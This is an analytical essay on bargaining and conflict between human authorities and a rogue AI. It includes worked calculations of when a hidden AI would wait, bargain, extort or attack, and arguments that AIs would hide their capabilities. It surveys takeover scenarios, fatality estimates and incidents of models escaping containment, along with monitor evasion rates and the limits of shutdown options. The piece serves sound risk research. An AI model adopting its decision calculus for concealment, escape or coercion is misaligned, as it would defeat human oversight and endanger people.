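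In Slantchev's model, fighting stops once both sides agree closely enough on how likely each outcome is. They don't have to agree on who would win, so a side can settle without believing it is beaten. Slantchev concludes that wars ending in complete military defeat should be rare, and that nobody starts out intending to fight one. In a correction to the article, Slantchev (2006) found a mistake in the proof that fighting lasts just long enough to reveal what one side knows. The exact timing is therefore doubtful, but Slantchev notes in the original article that several other models lead to much the same principle.

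A cyberattack would be harder to interpret than a battle, because banks have outages anyway and an AI could claim responsibility for an accident. Announcing the bank and the date beforehand would help show that the AI was responsible, but it would also give the authorities time to prepare. A weak AI would sometimes succeed by luck. In the example, it gets 0.6 one time in ten and 0.25 otherwise, an average of 0.285, so the attempt is worthwhile if the AI loses less than 0.035 by making it. Slantchev makes the same point about states. A side that knows it would lose a long war can gain from a short one if its opponent somewhat overestimates its strength. The prospect of a settlement can therefore encourage small attacks while discouraging large ones.

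### When limited fighting fails to produce a deal

Fighting can last a long time even if both sides are learning from it. In Slantchev's model, patient players are more willing to fight now for better terms later, and an AI that planned decades ahead might be very patient. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that costly fighting can also happen when both sides know everything relevant and gain nothing from the fighting itself. An exchange of outages and power cuts could therefore go on for months after both sides had stopped learning anything from it.

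A weak side may also be afraid to settle. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers a government that doesn't know whether rebels are too strong to eliminate or weak enough to destroy over time. The government would like to make a low offer that only weak rebels would accept, but accepting would reveal their weakness, which the government could then exploit. In the standoff, an AI that settled for 0.25 would reveal to the authorities that it probably had few copies left. If it expected them to start deleting again, it would do better to refuse and leave them unsure how many copies remained.

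A strong AI has its own reason to be careful about what it reveals. Mohseni analyses a case in which humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. If such AIs aren't too common and hiding their ability has little downside, all of them hide it, including those aligned with humans. The worked example instead assumes that authorities who see a strong AI will offer it more. Some would, but others would see the same outage as a reason to attack before the AI became even stronger. Slantchev's model leaves out this problem by assuming that both sides will keep any settlement they reach.

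### An AI that needs people

An AI that depends on humans has a reason for restraint even if it trusts no one. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone at once would lose the people who run its power stations and replace broken parts. The specialised chips it runs on (GPUs) last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a supply chain spread over several parts of the world, with only a few important companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

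An AI might work all this out for itself, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Testing them would be conspicuous. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade the right engineers to work for it, but it would need many of them, in many countries. None of this would deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival, but AI Impacts points out that such an AI would probably lack long-term goals and so have less reason to seek power.

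The usual objection is that the AI could attack before it had a chip factory, if it was confident enough that it could build one before its existing chips wore out. Stocks of fuel and spare parts would last longer once homes and offices had stopped using them. The AI would also have to weigh the danger of waiting, since humans might destroy it or build a rival AI. A commenter on the AI Impacts post said the question was how long the AI would need people to stay alive, and thought the post had overstated the difficulties by not looking for ways around them, as an AI in that position would.

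An AI's dependence on people would restrain it most when the authorities are not trying to destroy it. Suppose the AI cares only about surviving, and would have a 30% chance of rebuilding what it needs in time if it killed everyone. If it leaves people alive and they mostly leave it alone, its chance of surviving is 90%, so it does better to spare them. But if the authorities are deleting its copies every week and its chance of surviving has fallen to 20%, it does better to kill everyone. Dependence could therefore stop restraining the AI during a fight over its survival, when people would need that restraint.

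Robots would improve the AI's odds of rebuilding. By late 2026, AI models could control robots well enough for some simple factory work, but people still ran the power stations and chip plants. Better robotic hands would let robots do more of this work, but not all of it. As AI Impacts observes, most people already have hands that could do these jobs, yet the skills are still hard to learn. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. An AI could get better at cyberattacks much faster than it reduced its dependence on humans, or the reverse.

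Even if the AI depended completely on humans, total war would still be possible. The AI would have a reason to keep engineers alive and fed, and to preserve enough of the economy to support their work, but no reason to leave their governments able to resist. It could try to disable armies and ministries while keeping power stations open, much as an occupying army keeps a captured factory running. Its dependence also wouldn't restrain the authorities, who don't need the rogue copies for anything.

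### Options short of takeover

The less certain an AI was of winning a total war, the more it would have to consider how bad failure would be and what it could gain without fighting one. It could copy itself to more servers, resist being shut down, bargain for computing power, or earn money and pay its own bills. Arguments that a misaligned AI would seize power often assume that it could do so easily and in many ways. If it had only one or two routes to power, people could block them more easily, and the smaller gains would become more attractive.

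If an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and its best option short of takeover at 0.4, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the authorities are about to delete every copy of the AI and its best option short of takeover is worth only 0.05, a 10% chance of success is enough.

The value of the smaller options depends largely on how people respond to them. Human rebellions are often all-or-nothing, and a policy of destroying any AI that resisted at all would push an AI towards the same choice, since asking for one more server would carry the same penalty as attacking the grid. But rewarding every threat would invite the repeated extortion that Byrnes describes. The authorities would have to make modest behaviour more rewarding than an attack and at least as rewarding as making threats.

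### A limited conflict that humans lose

All these arguments are about how much fighting there would be. Mohseni's November 2026 model is about how well off humans would be under the agreement that replaced the fighting, compared with the world before AI. In the relevant case, the AI doesn't care about humans at all.

| Variable | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without human labour and institutions | 0 |
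| Working share | The smallest share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going | 0.1 |
| Human productivity | How much humans can do with a given amount of resources, compared with 1 before AI | 4 |
| Cost of conflict to humans | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| Bargaining power | The AI's advantage from things like patience, speed and the ability to commit itself, from 0 to 1 | Varies |

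Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is humans' share of all resources and s is their productivity. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With the AI's help, s is 4, so they need only a quarter of the resources to match that baseline.

An agreement can benefit both sides only if the AI's independence is low enough, because the AI will give up no more than the fraction of its output that it would lose without people. With these numbers, humans need a quarter of the output, so independence must be below 0.75. At zero independence, a mutually beneficial agreement therefore exists. Which agreement the two sides reach depends on their bargaining power.

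| AI's bargaining power | Humans' share of resources | Human welfare (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the AI would produce nothing without humans, yet humans still end up with about half the welfare they had before it existed. The AI needs them to keep working, and giving them a tenth of the resources is enough to ensure that. They accept because a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with 0.32.

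An important part of this result is that conflict would harm humans. If a breakdown did them no harm, they could refuse anything below their baseline, and Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get what it wanted without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off. But an AI could harm people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy. In the standoff, it would already have shown that it could stop their payments. That demonstration may keep the conflict small by making people willing to accept a worse deal.

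The model takes bargaining power as given, and doesn't show that an AI that needed people would have nearly all the bargaining power. Workers who could together shut down the AI's power supply might do quite well. Mohseni's result on competing suppliers explains why they would have to act together. If the AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group undercuts the others until it receives only what it would have got without an agreement, however badly the AI needs the input. Groups that control something the AI can't get elsewhere do much better. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group in that position stays above its baseline until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about the group. The rest of the population comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

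## The case that there would be no contest to limit

Both earlier positions assume that humans and the AI would be in conflict for some time while each could still hurt the other. Some writers on AI risk expect no such period, because they think an AI capable of defeating humanity would hide its aims until it could win immediately, and people would switch off any AI they caught before then. Neither case would involve threats, talks or gradual escalation.

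### An attack without warning

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every ability. As a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do, MIRI's *The Problem* describes a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer than people do. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in a Lawfare review, compares the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

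An AI with that much of an advantage would have no use for a demonstration. If it froze one bank's payments for five minutes, people would learn something about its abilities and start looking for its copies. MIRI expects it to stay hidden, or make itself indispensable, until it can strike decisively. It could prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer, killing everyone on Earth "within the same second". In Schelling's terms, this is brute force, not coercion, because nobody hears a threat or has a chance to comply.

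Soares gives two motives for such an attack in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI indifferent to people would want the energy and matter they depend on. It would also want to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals, which is a motive for preventive war. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for each person would use few resources compared with what the person needs to live.

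MIRI also rejects the argument that the AI would do better by trading. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker partner, but it doesn't follow that trading is better than taking what the partner has. In the bargaining model, people have almost nothing to bargain with when the AI is nearly certain to win and would lose little by fighting. The sides also couldn't learn from small battles and then settle, as they do in Slantchev's model. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" argument is that people get no second attempt after they lose control of an AI that can kill everyone.

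All this requires the AI to do without human labour, and AI Impacts doubts that it could if it killed everyone in today's society. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would have little trouble building its own industry. They disagree largely about whether it could build that industry before anyone noticed.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI that is writing to the authorities and threatening two banks probably can't yet win outright. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any disaster that served as one would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI. By the same reasoning, an AI that could win outright probably wouldn't give up surprise by making threats. The AI could be negotiating only to gain time, but that would still mean it needed time before it could win.

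### An AI caught early

People don't negotiate with an AI they can easily stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. In another case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both were product faults, and the obvious response was to restrict or repair the product.

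When a model misbehaves, developers usually train it further. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that they do this until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. MIRI warns that training against signs of dangerous reasoning can hide that reasoning. If so, a developer that removed every model it caught seeking power might keep some that did so more discreetly. Defeating weak AIs easily could then help produce the patient, hidden AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

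### Defeat by numbers

The writer Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. The calculation in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for

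10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for roughly 300 million copies working for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. The starting number depends heavily on the assumptions. An AI trained with a hundredth as much computation would begin with about 3 million copies.

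Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate and leaves aside why they would want to fight. They would behave well most of the time, like people in a country on the edge of revolution who avoid hopeless uprisings and wait for a real opportunity. Having many companies and governments with their own AIs would not protect humans if the AIs sided with one another.

The AIs' main weakness would be that people could shut down the places that house most of the servers. Karnofsky doubts this would stop them, because they would probably find a way to set up a headquarters that humans couldn't easily close. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, make a deal with a government, or use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company.

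Such a headquarters could lead to a standoff. Karnofsky thinks it could acquire enough destructive power and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People would know that the AIs there wanted autonomy and were gathering resources, but they might not know how large the threat was. This deterrence could last as long as neither side thought an attack worthwhile. But the headquarters would keep growing, and in Karnofsky's account the AIs attack once they have the resources. Governments that foresaw this would have the motive for preventive war that Goldstein describes.

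### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but warns that the estimates are low-effort and very speculative. Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that the AIs largely honor. The estimates assume that the AIs win, so they don't measure how likely that is or cover conflicts that end in a settlement.

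| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

The last row combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that humanity survives but about 35% of people die: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

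Industrial expansion would kill people only after the AIs had won. Their factories and power plants might heat the oceans or destroy the ecosystems people depend on. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. A very weak motive to spare people could therefore be enough. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have such a motive, and about a 70% chance that they would have one and that it would be enough. A commenter objected that a billionth of those resources could still be a galaxy, which an AI with only a slight preference for human survival would rather keep. Greenblatt replied that the estimate was about AIs that cared enough to give up that much.

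Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. They agree with Greenblatt that AIs with complete power and no reason at all to keep people alive would kill them, but disagree about how likely AIs are to have such a reason. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully safe.

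The takeover itself could kill more people if the AI were weaker. Suppose that releasing a pandemic would raise a weak AI's chance of victory from 40% to 60%, and a very strong AI's chance from 99.90% to 99.95%. If each would give up five percentage points of its chance of victory to avoid mass killing, the weak AI releases the pandemic and the strong one doesn't. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in reply to Soares that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to protect itself from them without killing them, while a very powerful one could easily make itself safe.

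Greenblatt adds that an AI with only partial control might kill people to keep what it had won, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many. A weaker AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while, but on balance Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people. A fight between near equals could therefore be deadlier while it lasted than a sudden takeover by an AI that didn't need to kill anyone to win.

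### Between a fault and a catastrophe

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the future of AI to find out what people mean by "loss of control". They found 40 relevant scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then proposed three levels of loss of control.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, below about $1.4 billion, that people can stop easily | An AI deletes a company's database |
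| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which people can never reverse | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion threshold is the inflation-adjusted version of one the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counts as a national event. Of the twelve concrete scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict. In the bounded example, people eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, and recovery is slow.

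So a good deal of the literature does describe harm between a faulty product and the end of humanity. The count covers only scenarios described in enough detail to estimate the economic damage, though, and a middle level of damage doesn't imply a middle level of fighting. People could win an all-out war against an AI with enormous losses, and the result would still be "bounded" because they had contained it. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity separately from persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop, but they used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't show harm that is severe but easy to stop, such as a large outage that an AI offers to end once people meet its demands.

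### What would produce a period of comparable power

The simplest way for a standoff to begin is for someone to discover the AI before it is ready. It can then no longer wait in secret and has to attack, bargain or submit. People might also be unable to remove it without economic damage. MIRI expects AI to become so entangled with the economy that shutting down advanced systems would be increasingly costly, and points out that finding one dangerous AI does not stop less cautious developers from building others.

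An undiscovered AI might also reveal itself if waiting became too risky. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1 and being destroyed or replaced at 0. An attack now has a 30% chance of success, and an attack in a year has a 90% chance. Revealing itself now and bargaining for computing power is worth 0.35.

| Chance that people find or replace the AI within a year | Value of waiting | Best choice |
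|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Wait |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Wait |
| 70% | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | Bargain |

With these numbers, the AI stays hidden unless the risk is above about 61%, so an AI that expects to grow quickly has a strong reason to wait. If another year would raise its chance of success only to 40%, it would do better to come forward at any risk above 12.5%. And if people offered it so little that bargaining was worth only 0.2, it would attack at once in the case shown in the last row.

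Developers keep replacing their models, which is one reason for the risk to be high. An AI that expected a more capable successor with different goals would have only a limited time to act, however patient it was. It could try to build a successor that shared its goals, but it would have to solve in secret the same alignment problem that its developers had failed to solve. It might prefer to escape and bargain while it still had some power. It would also be in the position of Weisiger's declining states, which were willing to take unusual risks.

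Urgent goals have a similar effect. If the AI values a result next year at 70% of the same result now, waiting in the middle row is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315, and bargaining becomes the better choice. Greenblatt also expects impatient AIs to be more willing to accept deals and less interested in taking over, since much of what they wanted could lose its value before they finished. But if they did take over, they would be less willing to slow their expansion to keep people alive.

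Rival AIs could force each other to act openly, because each would risk losing everything to another that moved first. In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano thought war between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, since an AI that developed even a few days faster could win a much larger share of the resources. Soares did not expect long struggles of that kind, because he thought a single AI could too easily gain a decisive advantage. Another participant thought there might well be several competing AIs but expected them to combine against people, as European colonial powers conquered other societies while fighting one another. A sceptic replied that AIs would find coordination hard for the same reasons people do. If the sceptic is right, human authorities might be able to ally with one AI against another, and no AI could count on being able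 to wait until victory was certain.

### How long such a period would last

The main objection is that AI would pass through the human range of ability too quickly for a contest to develop. MIRI notes that AI took about a year to go from never beating even the weakest professional players of the board game Go to never losing to the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of practice, without studying any human games. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post expected the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to take less than six months. Another thought that limits on energy, money, robots and legal permission would make the step much slower.

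Go is a poor guide to how long two sides in a war would stay evenly matched, because a program can practise it millions of times without needing anything from the outside world. MIRI itself expects weak AIs to be superhuman at some skills and subhuman at others, so an AI's military power might stay comparable to that of humans for longer than its best test scores suggest.

Authorities would have to decide how to respond even if they had only a few weeks. If they learned of the copies on Monday and had until Friday before the banks went offline, they would have to choose between attacking every known site and some kind of restraint. They would face that choice even if the AI would be unbeatable by the following year.

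But a short period would make restraint harder. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, and humans expect their chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 before the next round of bargaining. By Powell's condition they attack, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is greater than the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. If the same fall were spread over four rounds, each would bring a loss of 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 would be too small to rule out a deal.

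The speed depends partly on policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing AI research. The effect of a delay on the balance of power would depend on how capable AIs were when it began. If governments stopped development while AIs were still easy to switch off, any conflict would still amount to repairing faulty products. If they stopped it later, when AIs could already threaten a country's payments or power supply, the two sides might remain evenly matched for years, which would give them more time to reach a settlement but also more occasions to fight.

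## What humans could shut down, and at what cost

In the standoff, the authorities' main threat is to turn off the computers the AI runs on. A developer can halt its own systems in under a minute, while a nuclear-armed state could in principle try to burn out electronics across a continent. Larger measures reach more of the AI's copies but do far more harm to people, so threats to use them are less believable.

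| Measure | Effect on an AI with copies in many places | Effect on people | Who would have to agree | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one developer's systems | Stops copies on the developer's own computers | Delayed research, and lost services if the halt covers customers | The developer | Yes, by restarting the systems |
| Cut power to a data centre or region | Stops copies at known sites, but stored copies survive | Online services fail, and a regional cut also reaches homes and hospitals | Site owners, power companies and each country's government | Yes, by restoring the supply |
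| Shut down a national grid | Stops most copies in one country | Deaths and heavy losses from the first day | The government and grid operators, and in practice some neighbouring countries | Yes, but a restart takes many hours |
| Disrupt the global internet | Slows copying and coordination, but deletes nothing | Failures in finance, public safety and essential services | Many companies and governments | Mostly, though damaged cables need repair |
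| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Might destroy hardware, or might not | Mass casualties, and perhaps nuclear war | One nuclear-armed state could act alone | No |

### Halting one developer's systems

In September 2026, OpenAI had to stop a model during training. The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

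OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the company's second halt in three months. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce it until 25 September.

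By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects to every research task in which a model produces output. It stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself breaks down. Because it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 adds that the delay occurs because the system briefly stores permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

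The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. Staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The September run continued for five times that long. Monitors may also miss the problem. Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitors caught only eight of the 40 in all ten.

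This kind of halt needs only the developer's consent and mostly sets back the developer's own research. A government might be unwilling to order one. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

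The main limitation of a developer's halt system is that it doesn't connect to the rented servers, spread across several countries, on which the AI in the standoff runs. Some products restrict an agent's permissions instead. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, for a single request or for a company's entire account. That would stop an agent that works inside the company, but not one that had rented servers elsewhere under another name.

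A switch built into the chips would reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Authorities could stop a copy of the AI by letting the licence for its chips lapse, without sending anyone to the building. Every country with access to advanced chips would have to require the mechanism, and engineers would have to protect it against attack. Older chips would still run without a licence, and an AI could use them for five to seven years if they last as long as AI Impacts suggests.

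### Cutting power to a data centre or a region

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines more drastic measures. It considers only those the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It therefore excludes local power cuts. It also excludes attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, although Vermeer thinks both kinds of measure would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy. Where authorities know the targets, Vermeer expects cutting power to a group of data centres or a region to be better than any global measure.

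It is difficult to find every site where the AI is running. Suppose the AI has copies at forty sites of equal size, and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average they can switch off 95% of its computing power, but the chance that they find all forty sites is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Cutting the power can therefore greatly reduce what the AI can do, but will probably leave at least one copy running.

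Cutting the power also leaves the stored copies intact, so the AI can return when the power does unless someone has wiped the drives. That is a drawback if the authorities want to destroy the AI, but it helps if they want to bargain, because they can offer to turn the electricity back on, whereas they couldn't undo a bombing. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, a personal website that grades sixteen safeguards by the harm they would do to people, estimates that destroying the largest known data centres would cause damage that took years to repair and cost trillions of dollars, though it gives no calculation.

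Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, so cutting the grid connection may not shut one down without the owner's cooperation. Most also serve many other customers. Vermeer cites an estimate that the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia, carried 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016. Blacking out a region like that would disrupt hospitals, shops and government offices far away. To shut down sites abroad, the authorities would need another government to act, and that government might not want to lose its own services over a threat to another country's banks.

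If the authorities black out one site for an hour as a warning, they also reveal to the AI that they know about that site. It can then move its copies as soon as the power returns, or earlier if they announced the cut. A surprise cut at every known site would avoid this, but it would no longer be a warning.

### Shutting down a national grid

No government has blacked out its own country to stop an AI, so the best evidence of the harm this would do comes from accidental blackouts. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday. Operators restored the Spanish transmission network by about four the next morning, with help from France and Morocco. Spain's main business association put the losses at about €1.6 billion, or roughly 0.1% of a year's GDP. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, including some from generator fumes and a candle fire.

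Such counts leave out people who die of an illness that the blackout made worse. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell looked for these deaths in New York City after the August 2003 blackout by comparing the number of deaths with the number normally expected. They estimated about 90 extra deaths, most of them from disease. The city had about eight million people, so at the same rate, an outage of about a day would kill about 560 people in a country of 50 million. This is only a rough estimate, because a hot city full of tall buildings isn't typical.

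Longer outages can be much worse. In February 2021, many homes in Texas had no electricity for days during a severe freeze. State health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, though some of those people would have died even with the power on. A planned shutdown could be less deadly because hospitals could prepare and operators could protect their equipment, but a public warning would also reach the AI.

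Despite this harm, a national shutdown would stop copies in only one country, and data centres with generators would keep running until their fuel ran out. People need water, heat and medicine every day, while a stored copy would lose only time. A blackout would therefore put much pressure on an AI only if delay mattered to it, as it might if its goals were urgent, if a rival was growing stronger, or if people were using the time to find and delete its copies.

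In practice, a country's decision to shut down its grid would also depend on its neighbours. Spain and Portugal lost power together because their grids are connected, and Spain restarted with electricity from countries that still had it. If a whole continent shut down at once, operators would have no such help, and the restart would probably take longer.

*AI Takeover Failsafes* argues that shutting down every power grid in the world would collapse civilisation and put billions of people at immediate risk. It also argues that the option will disappear once robots can maintain solar panels and batteries without people, which it guesses is 10 to 20 years away. After that, a global blackout might do more damage to humans than to the AI.

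### Disrupting the global internet

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to keep its existing copies from working together. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that current models run across several data centres, and that an AI trying to survive would spread to any others it could reach. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options as viable possibilities" without asking how well they would work.

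The RAND paper examines three ways of disrupting the network, each of which depends on different people.

| Target | What the United States would need | Why the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| The routes that traffic takes between networks | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably abroad | It could set up other routes through smaller or private networks |
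| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
| The physical connections | Action at hundreds of sites in many countries | Private cables, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

Nine of the twelve root-server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers shutting down the root servers perhaps the most practical of the three options. But nearly 2,000 copies of the servers exist around the world, and many smaller computers keep their own record of the addresses, so most name lookups would keep working for about a day. People rely on names because numerical addresses are hard to remember, but an AI could remember them easily, so the shutdown might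 hurt people more than the AI.

The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where different companies' networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people and almost unanimous international agreement, and Vermeer judges it impossible to do quickly enough to be useful. Disabling a few of the busiest exchanges and cable groups could still disrupt most traffic. That might make it hard for copies of the AI on different continents to share large amounts of data, even if they could still exchange short messages.

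National internet shutdowns give some idea of the economic cost. When Egypt cut off its internet for five days in early 2011, the OECD estimated direct losses of at least $90 million, excluding the effect on industries such as tourism. In 2016 the consulting firm Deloitte put the cost of a shutdown in a highly connected country at $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that is roughly $800 million a day.

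Both figures probably understate what a global shutdown would cost now. They are old, and they describe one country losing its connection while the rest of the world stays online. Payments, traffic control and industrial plants now also depend on the internet. Deaths from a shutdown are harder to estimate, because governments often shut down the internet during unrest, when people are dying for other reasons.

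Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to coordinate the search. A shutdown could also make a settlement harder to reach. If the authorities cut the copies off from one another, the copy they are negotiating with may be unable to tell the others to stop attacking after it has agreed to a deal.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

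A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage the electronics attached to them. A single pulse covers a large area, so it could in theory affect computers that the authorities haven't located. Vermeer treats such an explosion as a possible last resort against an AI that threatens humanity's existence.

The area that receives a strong pulse is much smaller than the area that receives any pulse at all. Vermeer estimates that one detonation produces more than 75% of the peak strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

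15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations.

They would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer doubts that anyone could settle the question without setting off a real pulse. The power grid may be more vulnerable than the computers, in which case the attack would mainly cause a very destructive blackout.

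The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover while people still had no power, telephones or computers, in which case the attack would help the AI.

The United States could launch such an attack without anyone's permission, but to other countries the missiles would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that nuclear-armed rivals, and even partners, might retaliate unless they had received a convincing explanation beforehand. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers, but persuading China to accept nuclear explosions over its territory would require far more trust.

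### Using other software against the AI

Vermeer also considers specialised software that would pursue the AI from one computer to another. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find and remove copies of the AI. Either would do less damage to infrastructure than a blackout or a pulse, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work. However, nobody has built them, and the idea remains highly speculative.

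The hunter would need enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent, but this may conflict with the need to keep it under human control. The hunter's advantage would be computing power, since the authorities could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to take what it could from poorly defended machines. The digital vermin raise a similar control problem, because an off switch would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

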